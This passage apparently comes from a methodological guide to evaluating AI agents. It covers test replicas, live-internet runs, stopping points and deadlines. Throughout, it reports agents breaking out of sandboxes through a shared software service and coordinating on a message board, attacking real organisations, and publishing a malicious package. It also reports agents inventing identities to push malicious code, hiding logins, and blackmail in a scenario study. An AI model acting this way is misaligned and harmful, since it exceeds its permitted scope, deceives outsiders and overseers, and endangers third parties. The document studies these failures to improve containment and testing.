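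Even 1 in 16 may be too high, because a test by parts tells the agent what to do next. In the full threat, the agent has to form the plan itself, carry passwords and half-working programs from one stage to the next, and remember hours later what they are for. It could pass every part and still fail the whole. Chen and colleagues caution more generally that results at one level may not carry over to another, and cite a METR trial in which software developers took longer with agent tools than without. A simple check is to run two neighbouring parts as a single task. If the success rate is far below the product of the two separate rates, the agent is failing to get from one part to the next.

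An agent's failure at one part of a task shows that it can't complete the whole task only if every route requires that part and nobody can help the agent past it. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model Mythos 5 tried to get a phone number so that it could open an account. It couldn't find a free one, tried several ways of raising the money to buy one without success, and then got the account without a number. A test of whether it could obtain a phone number would have recorded a failure, and anyone who relied on that failure as evidence of safety would have been wrong.

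### What a replica leaves out

A replica of a network lets the agent attempt the whole attack chain in one run, as in AISI's simulated corporate attack, The Last Ones. But replicas usually leave out people, and each omission biases the result differently.

An agent tested without defenders looks more capable than it is, because it can act in ways that a security team would notice. Defenders also provoke behaviour that an evaluator would want to see. AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests in July 2026 in which agents had live internet access. When someone publicly challenged a change that one agent had proposed to open-source software, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. In a replica with nobody to challenge it, the agent would have had no reason to hide what it had done.

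An evaluator who adds defenders to a test should also avoid making them unrealistically good at detecting intrusions. Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during tests, and neither of the two that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed.

Leaving bystanders out of a test makes an agent look less harmful than it is. In the same run where it sought a phone number, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package aimed at a fictional company. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that the agent had no information about. In a replica with no other users, the evaluator would have recorded the attack as a clever solution that harmed no one.

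The effect of removing real consequences depends on the model. An agent that believes its target is fake may do things it would refuse to do to a real company, so a test on a replica can overstate its willingness to attack. One of Anthropic's internal research models stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real. Opus 4.7 recognised a real target in four runs and carried on in all of them, so a replica would not have overstated its willingness to attack.

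Replicas are also tidier than the systems they copy. The company that wants the maintenance agent probably has forgotten accounts, and old passwords in files that nobody has opened for years. If the replica lacks them, the agent will look safer in the test than it is.

### AISI's runs on the live internet

AISI's July tests compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Seven models made a total of 122 runs. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it turned off the developers' classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

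| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human reviewer refused to approve it. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

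The 21 per cent for Mythos 5 is a poor estimate of how often it would do this elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access key that another developer's agent had left in public. An evaluator can wipe a sealed environment between runs but cannot wipe the internet. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so the formulas for independent runs do not apply to them.

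The task also contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI doubts that this fully explains the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but gave no rules for using the internet. AISI had previously seen no clear need for such rules with models trained to behave well.

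AISI was measuring the agents' abilities, but it accidentally obtained evidence of their inclination to deceive outsiders, which nobody had asked them to do. It would not have seen this in a sealed range. The tests showed that these models can deceive people without being prompted, but under conditions that do not apply to the public versions. AISI is still unsure how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

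### Tests that were open by mistake

In other tests, the evaluators meant to block internet access, but a mistake left it open. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. All six involved test environments that Irregular had supplied. The models were told in their prompts that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but were given no limits on where they could look for the hidden string.

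The rate of six in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, may understate the risk, because the useful denominator is the number of runs in which the connection was open and the agent had some reason to use it. Anthropic does not give that number, which could be much smaller than 141,006.

OpenAI had a similar case with Irregular. The name of a fictional target matched a real web address, and the model broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the simulation. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reports Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave a Meta model internet access, and that the model then exploited a flaw in another company's service. Irregular normally checks that its invented companies don't exist, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, but missed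 this one.

Several developers' tests failed together because they relied on the same supplier. A commentary in SC Media reports Irregular's view that its customers' disclosures all stem from one issue in one test scenario, although Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios. The total number of incidents is also unknown. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* did not give a number.

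These cases show that telling an agent it has no internet access does nothing to keep it off the internet. If the statement is false, it may even do harm, because an agent that believes it is offline will mistake real companies for part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early in its run that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Before each batch of runs, evaluators should try to reach the internet from inside the environment and check that no invented name belongs to anyone. Both checks take little effort, as does searching old transcripts. Anthropic had identified all three incidents, the earliest from April, by the second day of its review.

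Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the training of models to act as intended. An operational failure explains well how the agents reached real systems, but less well why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a system was real. AISI's runs are also evidence against it as a general explanation, because internet access was deliberately open in those runs and some agents still targeted outsiders.

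### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. The test environment was supposed to be closed, but the agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had no direct internet access but shared an internal service for installing software, which did have an outside connection.

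That service also connected the agents to each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for METR, with OpenAI's cooperation. Of tens of thousands of agents, roughly 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Together they reached some milestones that none could have reached alone. If an evaluator runs many agents at once on shared services, each agent's scope may include all the others, and a test by parts on a single agent will underestimate what the group can do.

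Tasks that nobody could solve played a large part. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. A task in the unsolved group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, but Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task. Evaluators should therefore confirm that every task has a solution within the permitted scope, and give the agent a way to report that it hasn't found one.

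OpenAI gave its agents different amounts of reasoning, some far beyond what its public products allow, and the agents that reasoned more were more likely to join the message board. Because OpenAI chose these amounts, this comparison is better evidence than OpenAI's account of the sandbox breach during the NanoGPT speedrun that run length matters. An evaluator who raises the token limit to measure ability properly should strengthen the containment first and expect more attempts to leave the environment.

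The agents' beliefs about scoring also drove the attack. OpenAI's technical report says they were looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had the right answer but expected the scorer to reject it unless they had used the intended method. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Hiding the answers better would not have removed this motive, though telling the agents how the scoring worked might have.

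OpenAI also missed chances to stop its tests. An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, after repairing the software service, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. Monitoring is of little use unless the people who receive the alerts know which behaviour should end a test.

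### Realism without endangering outsiders

Testers need a wide scope to see behaviour like that of AISI's agents, but a wide scope also exposes people outside the test to that behaviour. Narrowing the scope can also create danger. In May 2026, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents, but the internet was blocked, which made the task impossible. The agent responded by attacking the software service to get out. It failed, but agents in later runs succeeded.

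Irregular has cut off all internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them, according to a source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular had argued that controlled access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet. Testing without internet access is safer, but it may underestimate what an attacker could do with the model.

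Filtered access is a compromise between open internet access and none. AISI is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges and will now require a justification for every decision to allow internet access. OpenAI is restricting its research systems to approved destinations. Filtering takes engineering work, and every approved service is another possible way out, as the software service was. A stored copy of the web avoids live contact with outsiders, but missing pages can make tasks impossible, so somebody has to check each task against the copy.

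Clearer instructions take almost no effort to write. Anthropic thinks its models would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. However, a propensity test is meant to measure what an agent is inclined to do, and if the prompt forbids touching outside systems, the test measures whether the agent obeys that rule instead. Instructions cannot replace containment. One agent in the Hugging Face attack recognised that its task did not cover real outside systems and paused, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

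AISI and OpenAI are both adding monitors that watch tests as they run. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm or pause the activity. The package that Mythos 5 published did all its damage in about an hour, so staff could meet both deadlines and still be too late. On the live internet, a monitor has to block risky actions before the agent takes them, which will sometimes interrupt harmless runs. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so its claim is weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch a different one.

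Evaluators can also vary the safeguards depending on what they are testing. OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the software and standing instructions of its public product. A propensity test should therefore normally include the safeguards that the product will have, while a capability test without them should be run in the most closed environment that still allows a valid result. Neither test shows what an unprotected agent would do with wide access. The hundredfold figure comes from OpenAI's own early experiments on a failure it already knew about.

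These measures do not guarantee containment. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Evaluators therefore also need a way to trace failures they discover later. The SC Media commentary proposes that they keep a dated record of each run's software version, actual network access, targets and safeguards, and that contracts require them to tell every affected customer about a fault, even if it was found in someone else's test.

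The evaluator of the maintenance agent can answer most of the company's question without the internet, because the accounts at risk are inside the company. A suitable test would use a replica with real software and a few forgotten passwords, and a person on duty would answer the agent's messages and investigate alarms. Each run would have its own copy of every supporting service so that agents in different runs could not find each other. The product's usual safeguards would stay on. This test would not cover how the agent treats outsiders, but the company can deal with that by denying the agent internet access on the real job.

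## Deciding how far a harmful course of action may run

In a replica of the company's network, the maintenance agent can log in with a stranger's password without hurting anyone. The evaluator could stop the run when the agent starts looking for the password, or let it log in, change settings and write its report at the end of the job. This choice can change the reported rate of misbehaviour several times over and can even reverse the ranking of two agents.

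### Four stopping points

An evaluator can stop a test as early as the agent's first suspicious step, such as opening a colleague's files to look for a password. These steps are more common than the harm they might lead to, so a small test will probably record some. On real systems, the evaluator may have to stop here. But the count will include agents that would have turned back and agents that had an innocent reason to look.

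A test of GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026, shows the size of this error. The agent had a browsing task but could reach only a simulated message board, where planted messages urged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access.

| What the agent did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Found the board | at least 97.5% | at least 97.5% |
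| Engaged with it | 84% | 27% |
| Followed the improper instructions | 52% | 0% |

If OpenAI had stopped the runs at the first engagement, Astra's failure rate would have been 27 per cent, although it never did what the messages asked. OpenAI revised this test repeatedly to provoke bad behaviour, so none of the percentages is an estimate of what happens in ordinary use.

Counting suspicious thoughts instead of steps exaggerates even more. In another OpenAI test, Astra's written reasoning referred to the presence of other agents or contact with them in just under 4 per cent of runs, but Astra arguably tried to make contact in only 0.2 per cent.

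The second stopping point is the attempted act, when the agent enters the password, whether or not it works. This is usually the best measure of inclination, since a failed login shows the same willingness as a successful one. But people can disagree about where an attempt begins. In a test of whether agents get consent before certain actions, OpenAI found that the model monitoring the runs and the model grading them sometimes disagreed about which action had needed consent, partly because it was unclear whether saving a draft counted as carrying out the action. An evaluator can avoid most of these disputes by deciding before the runs start exactly which command or tool call counts as an attempt.

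If the run continues until the act is complete, the evaluator sees whether the agent follows through and how much damage it does, which is what a capability test needs. Completion is a less reliable measure of inclination because it misses failed attempts.

The last stopping point comes after the act, once the evaluator has seen what the agent does next. The agent may keep using the account, hide what it did, report it or undo it. This shows whether the people responsible for the agent would find out. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In answer to some follow-up questions, the model repeated false claims to a human or withheld a correction. Apollo would have missed this if it had stopped each run at the false label.

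There were only 17 cases in 10,000 runs, which left little to study. Follow-up questions also change what the evaluator is measuring, because an agent that admits to something when asked might never have volunteered it. The evaluator should therefore wait for the agent's own report before asking anything.

Testers also need to interpret an agent's explanations with care. AISI followed up its tests on the live internet by asking several models whether the target of their attack was real (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5's answers contained more invalid justifications than the other models' answers. This finding is useful, but a justification given after an attack may not be the reason for it.

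Undoing the act is the hardest response to score, because an agent that restores the setting it changed has corrected a mistake but has also removed the evidence if it doesn't tell the engineer.

### One hundred invented runs

The numbers in this example are invented. A nightly backup fails because the maintenance agent's account can't access one of the servers. An old settings file contains an administrator's password, and an on-call engineer could grant the agent access if it asked. The evaluator runs this scenario 100 times with each of two agents, A and B, and lets every run continue until the agent writes its report.

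| Stopping point | What counts | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suspicious step | Searches the administrator's files for a password | 40 | 20 |
| Attempted act | Enters the password | 22 | 18 |
| Completed act | Gets in and changes a setting | 15 | 17 |
| Afterwards | Deletes the record of the login or lies about it | 3 | 12 |

The evaluator could truthfully report that agent A misbehaved in 40, 22, 15 or 3 per cent of runs. The 40 per cent figure includes 18 runs in which the agent found the password, or looked for it, and then left it alone. In another 7 runs it entered the password but failed to get in, perhaps because it tried the wrong server. If the evaluator counted only completed acts, those 7 runs would be recorded as clean, although the agent was as willing to misuse the account as in the 15 that succeeded.

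Agent A told the engineer about the login in 7 of those 15 runs, and in 2 of the 7 it also restored the setting. It left the login out of its report in 5 runs and actively hid it in 3. Whether to count the 5 omissions as concealment is a matter of judgement, but a company that relies on the report to learn of such actions would probably want to count all 8.

Agent B looks half as risky as A if the runs stop at the first step, the search for a password. If the runs continue, B completes the act slightly more often than A and conceals the login four times as often. B rarely starts a search, but 18 of its 20 searches led to a login attempt, compared with 22 of 40 for A. Readers can see this if the evaluator publishes all four counts. A company that saw only one of them might well choose the wrong agent.

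The later counts are less precise because they come from fewer runs. Agent A concealed 3 of its 15 completed acts, or 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 48 per cent. To narrow this interval without repeating the whole scenario, the evaluator can save the state of the system at each completed act and resume from there several times. Ten two-hour continuations from each of the 15 states would take 300 agent-hours, a quarter of the evaluator's budget, and would still cover only 15 different situations.

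When a run is stopped, its data on later steps are censored, meaning the evaluator cannot tell what the agent would have done. If a monitor had halted all 40 of agent A's searches, the evaluator would not know how many would have led to a login. If the agent logs in at hour 23 and the time limit stops it before it writes its report, the evaluator does not know whether the report would have disclosed the login. Evaluators who want to measure concealment should therefore extend a run past its normal limit once the agent has committed the harmful act, at least until the agent has reported.

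### A simulated attack that ran to its end

AISI's live tests had shown that models sometimes attack outsiders, but nobody could responsibly let such an attack finish on the real internet. In September 2026 the institute therefore published a test in which an attack could run to completion. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) examines one kind of harm, the supply-chain attack, in which an attacker puts malicious code into software that the real target is likely to install.

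The agent had to solve a difficult cybersecurity challenge with a specified target. Internet access appeared to have been switched on by accident. According to OpenAI, other language models simulated the results of every tool call, so the agent could not reach any real system or person. AISI switched off the model's cyber classifiers and gave it the maximum amount of reasoning.

Most runs started from a compaction message that described previous failed attempts at the challenge, so AISI could study a late stage of a long job in a short run. AISI used some of its scenarios in early testing and the remaining 90 to measure how often the behaviour occurred.

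Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

In some runs Astra also made legitimate contributions to the simulated project to build trust before it submitted malicious code. An evaluator who stopped the run at the first contribution would have recorded only an agent helping a software project. This is a strong reason to let a simulated attack continue, because its early steps may look harmless or even generous.

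AISI's later investigation of Mythos 5 used a similar test and divided the behaviour into five stages, from investigating an outside party to trying to deliver malicious code to it. Counts at each stage distinguish a model that only investigates from one that reaches the last stage. The last stage is harder to interpret because nothing is really delivered in a simulation, so there is little difference between an attempted and a completed attack. How far an agent gets may also depend on how gullible another language model makes the simulated developers.

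The 29.2 per cent figure applies to an agent that has already failed several times and seems to have found an open internet connection. To estimate the risk per job, an evaluator would also need to know how often agents end up in that position. If it happened in 1 job in 100, and the model then behaved as it did in the test, the risk would be about 0.3 per cent. Normal safeguards would probably lower it further.

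The wording of the task had a large effect. In runs that OpenAI describes, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) when they excluded it more explicitly. The 12 per cent is well below the later 29.2 per cent, probably because the mix of scenarios was different, so the effect of the wording should be judged only by comparing these two rates of 12 and 0.4 per cent. Two attacks in 500 independent runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3 per cent, which is high for an act that the instructions rule out.

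A model can reason about the rules and still break them. In a group of runs chosen because they were likely to lead out of scope, Astra considered the permitted scope in its reasoning every time but often went on to attack targets outside it.

Another test puts the two OpenAI models in the opposite order. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the Hugging Face intrusion, and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby service that the agent had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted service in 55.4 per cent of runs. Astra did so in none, though OpenAI cautions that this result is limited evidence about other tasks. Astra was therefore safer when the forbidden shortcut was a service inside the test environment but more dangerous when it was an outside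 software project, so a company that has seen only one of these tests doesn't know which model to prefer.

AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of its result. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out its flaws. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would act on real systems. But models have also been wrong about whether an environment was simulated, as Claude sometimes was in the incidents that Anthropic investigated.

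### When the scenario leaves no other way

AISI's agents could always have reported that the challenge was too hard. An earlier study, *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), made the harmless options much less attractive. In its most famous scenario, an agent that handles a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the agent down. The evaluators then check whether the agent sends him a blackmail threat, so the test measures an attempted act, one of the four stopping points.

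*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints the summary that Anthropic published with a study of 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail or helped with corporate espionage "when these behaviors were necessary to pursue their goals". Models from every major developer tested showed at least some willingness to do this. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

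The main dispute is over the word "necessary". If the scenario closes every harmless route to the goal, the agent has to choose between causing harm and failing, and a critic can fairly object that agents rarely face that choice in real jobs. A secret about the person who threatens the agent may also look like a hint about what the agent is supposed to do.

The objection is right about frequency, because a high rate of blackmail in this scenario does not show how often agents blackmail people at work. Almost no agents will ever be in that position. The objection is weaker against the claim that the models were willing to blackmail someone. They could still have accepted failure, as we would expect of an employee who is about to be dismissed and knows the manager's secret. A test that leaves an agent only failure and harm is a reasonable way to find out whether it will accept failure.

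A test with no harmless route can't show whether the agent would prefer one. OpenAI's tests in realistic workplace applications address this question more directly, because every task could be completed safely, although the instructions were deliberately ambiguous and the permissions complicated. GPT-5.6 Sol still produced a harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8 per cent of runs, and Astra did so in 3.4 per cent. The lack of a safe route can't explain these outcomes, but carelessness could, so they are weaker evidence that the agents are willing to do harm on purpose.

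An evaluator can learn more by running one scenario in several versions. In the first, the agent might have to choose between causing harm and failing at its task. The second might add a slow but legitimate way to reach the goal, and the third might add a person the agent can ask for help. If the agent stops acting harmfully once it has another option, the company's best protection may be to make sure it always has one, but if the harmful behavior persists, the problem lies with the agent.

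### Someone to ask

Giving an agent a way to reach a human can change the result a great deal. In OpenAI's workplace tests, some runs included a confirmation policy, which requires the agent to stop and get the user's approval before certain actions, such as making a purchase. Users get this policy by default. The table shows the percentage of runs with each outcome.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
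|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data leak | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Sol's overall rate fell by more than half, and its rate of unauthorised transactions fell by about four-fifths. Astra's overall rate barely changed, and its data leaks did not fall. The policy both gives the agent a reason to ask and tells it which actions are sensitive, and the comparison cannot separate these two effects. To measure the effect of the channel alone, OpenAI would need a version that lists the sensitive actions but gives the agent nobody to ask.

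It also matters whether a person or an automated system answers an agent's request for permission. In AISI's simulated attacks, Astra asked for permission in 81 per cent of cases, by OpenAI's account, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. In 27 per cent of cases it went ahead even though it had received only automated messages, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission.

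This makes the headline rates for Astra and Sol harder to compare than they appear. A person who answered "no" might have stopped some of Astra's attacks, but could not have affected Sol, which asked no questions. The automated reply may also have raised Astra's rate, because "use your best judgement" can be read as consent. But an agent that asks for permission has shown that it knows it needs it, so going ahead after an automatic message is hard to excuse as a misunderstanding of the rules.

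Whether to leave the channel out depends on the job. If the maintenance agent will work at night with nobody on call, a test without a channel is accurate. If the real job does have a channel, leaving it out can still be a sensible way to make the test stricter, because messages get lost and engineers sleep through alarms. An agent that stays within its permissions when it has no one to turn to will probably also do so when it has someone, so a good result on the stricter test is reassuring.

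A bad result is harder to use. If an engineer always answers the agent within five minutes in real use but the test leaves her out, the agent may break rules that it would otherwise have no reason to break. The evaluator can report how often the agent broke rules when it could not get help, but cannot give the company that rate as the risk in real use. The test is also unrealistic if the agent is told it can ask for help through a channel that never works, unless the purpose is to see how it responds.

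Adding a channel can also make a test too easy. A simulated engineer who notices every problem and refuses every doubtful request will prevent harm that a tired engineer would allow. For the maintenance agent, the evaluator could run the backup scenario with an engineer who grants access, one who refuses, one who does not reply until morning, and an automatic message like AISI's. The runs with a refusal are probably the most informative, because an agent that asks, is refused and logs in anyway has done something worse than one that never thought to ask. The evaluator should also give the agent some ordinary jobs and count how many questions it asks during them, because staff who get forty requests a night will soon approve them without reading.

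The evaluator can now decide in advance what happens if the agent obtains a stranger's password in the fifth hour. If the agent is working on the company's real systems, the run stops at that point. If it is working in the replica, the run continues, with the engineer available, until the agent either finishes the job without using the password or uses it and writes its report.

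## When the agent knows or guesses the limit

The maintenance agent may know that its test lasts two hours, because the instructions give the limit or a counter shows how many tokens remain. It may also guess the limit. In either case, it can behave differently from an agent that expects to work all day. The evaluator will then learn how it acts in a two-hour job, when the company wants to know how it acts in a 24-hour one.

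### Why the last round matters

Game theory gives a simple reason why knowing when an interaction will end changes behaviour. Suppose two agents share a server for three rounds. In each round, both choose at the same time whether to take a fair share of the processor or grab as much as they can. If both share, each gets 3 points. If both grab, each gets 1. If only one grabs, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

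In round three, grabbing earns more whatever the other agent does, and there is no later round in which the other could retaliate, so both grab. Both can foresee this in round two, so they know that sharing then won't get the other to share in round three, and they grab again. The same reasoning applies to round one. Each agent ends up with 3 points instead of the 9 it would have earned if both had shared throughout. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

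The argument fails if neither agent knows which round is the last. Suppose another round follows with probability δ each time, and each agent shares until the other grabs, then always grabs. Sharing throughout earns 3/(1 − δ) on average, while grabbing now earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Sharing earns at least as much if δ is 1/2 or more.

Real agents don't calculate perfectly or care only about points. But an agent that behaves well only for the sake of later rounds has no reason to do so in the last one, while an agent that simply tends to share will keep sharing to the end. The last round can therefore show why an agent behaved well earlier, but only if the agent believes nothing comes after it. An agent that expects the company to start using it after the test still has a reason to behave well in the last round.

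### Agents trained against a clock

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, a time limit can change which action is best. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) argues that if the time limit is part of the task itself, the agent's input should include the time left. Otherwise, situations that differ only in the time left look identical to the agent, even when they call for different actions.

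Their simplest example is a game in which the agent can wait for no reward or jump for a reward of 1. After jumping it is stuck, and loses 1 point in every remaining step. A jump with k steps left, counting the jump itself, earns 2 − k in total, which is a loss with three steps left, zero with two and a gain of 1 with one. An agent that knows how many steps are left waits until the last one and then jumps. If it can't tell, the best it can do is never jump.

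In another example, a car has to reach an exit. Each move in the queue has a 50 per cent chance of taking it forward one place. Overtaking has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, but a 10 per cent chance of causing a crash. With two places to go and two moves left, the car reaches the exit in 25 per cent of cases by queuing and 64 per cent by overtaking. With unlimited time, queuing always succeeds, while overtaking on every move succeeds in 79 per cent of cases. Agents that knew how much time was left learned to take more risks as it ran out. Similarly, if the maintenance agent has ten minutes to finish a backup, using a stranger's password may be the riskier option that gives it a better chance of finishing in time.

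How training treats the limit also affects what an agent learns. When Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot to cover as much ground as possible in a fixed time, it learned to throw itself forward at the end, and would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. They then changed the training to treat the limit as an interruption and to include an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. After training this way in episodes of only 200 steps, the robot could hop for at least a million steps.

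### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

Language models also take account of how long a game will last. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes an earlier tournament in which models played repeated games much like the server example. In their written reasoning across nearly 32,000 decisions, the models discussed the time horizon and the opponent's strategy.

In the 2026 study, Payne put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Payne scored the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and full nuclear war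 at 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions.

Twelve games had an explicit deadline and nine did not. The table shows the two models with the sharpest contrast.

| | GPT-5.2, no deadline | GPT-5.2, deadline | Claude, no deadline | Claude, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of highest escalation in each game | 175 | 900 | about 850 | about 850 |
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

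GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its appearances without a deadline and in every appearance with one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign in turn 19, just before the deadline. Claude escalated about equally with and without a deadline, so deadlines do not affect every model the same way.

Simulated accidents slightly inflated GPT-5.2's median of 900. The simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and this caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. Judging by the ranges that Payne gives for each scenario, the median would be roughly 790 without those accidents, still far above 175.

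A more serious problem is that each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two. The deadline games included a regime fighting for survival and a state that feared a first strike, either of which might provoke escalation without a deadline. In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that the "existential framing and time pressure" might bias its judgement. Its mix of opponents also differed. Against other models, it played four games without a deadline, one of them against Gemini, and eight with a deadline, five of them against Gemini. Payne acknowledges the problem with the scenarios but argues that the models' consistency across them points to the deadline as the cause. That is plausible, but there were too few games to establish it.

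The study is even weaker evidence about ordinary work. Its rules rewarded the side that escalated further, and a losing side had nothing to gain from restraint once time ran out. By contrast, an agent that misses a backup deadline can usually report the problem and let somebody finish the job in the morning. Payne's recommendation to test models under different time frames is still sound, and it is easy to follow. The evaluator can keep everything else the same and run the backup scenario with no deadline, with a deadline that leaves ample time, and with one the agent cannot meet by permitted means.

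### Can agents tell how much they have left?

An agent can plan around a limit only if it has some idea of how much work remains. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well five models could estimate this. They recorded each model attempting tasks without a budget, then showed it the record up to a given turn and asked it to estimate the remaining cost as a range or declare the task impossible. The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, searches for information, software repairs and managing a simulated warehouse.

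A range scored zero if it missed the true cost. Otherwise the score was

1 − (width of the range / true remaining cost)

or zero if the range was wider than the true cost. If 1,000 tokens remained, an estimate of 800 to 1,200 scored 0.6, and an estimate of 900 to 950 scored nothing.

On every kind of task, all five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result, with ranges that contained the true cost about half the time in the warehouse. Skill at the task correlated only weakly with skill at estimating (about 0.35). In the information searches, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 solved more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but gave worse estimates.

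The models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. If agents behave like this under a real limit, they will be tempted to take improper shortcuts mostly near the end, when they discover that they are behind schedule. Lin and colleagues did not test this, because their agents worked without a budget and estimated the cost only afterwards.

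Their results do suggest stopping a run as soon as the model declares the task impossible. This would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens spent on failed runs, but lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. It might also prevent harm, since the agents that looked for ways to cheat before the Hugging Face intrusion had usually received an impossible task. Training may help agents recognise such tasks sooner. In the box puzzle, it raised a small model's accuracy at judging feasibility from 25.5 to about 90 per cent, but the model's estimated cost ranges still missed the actual cost more than half the time.

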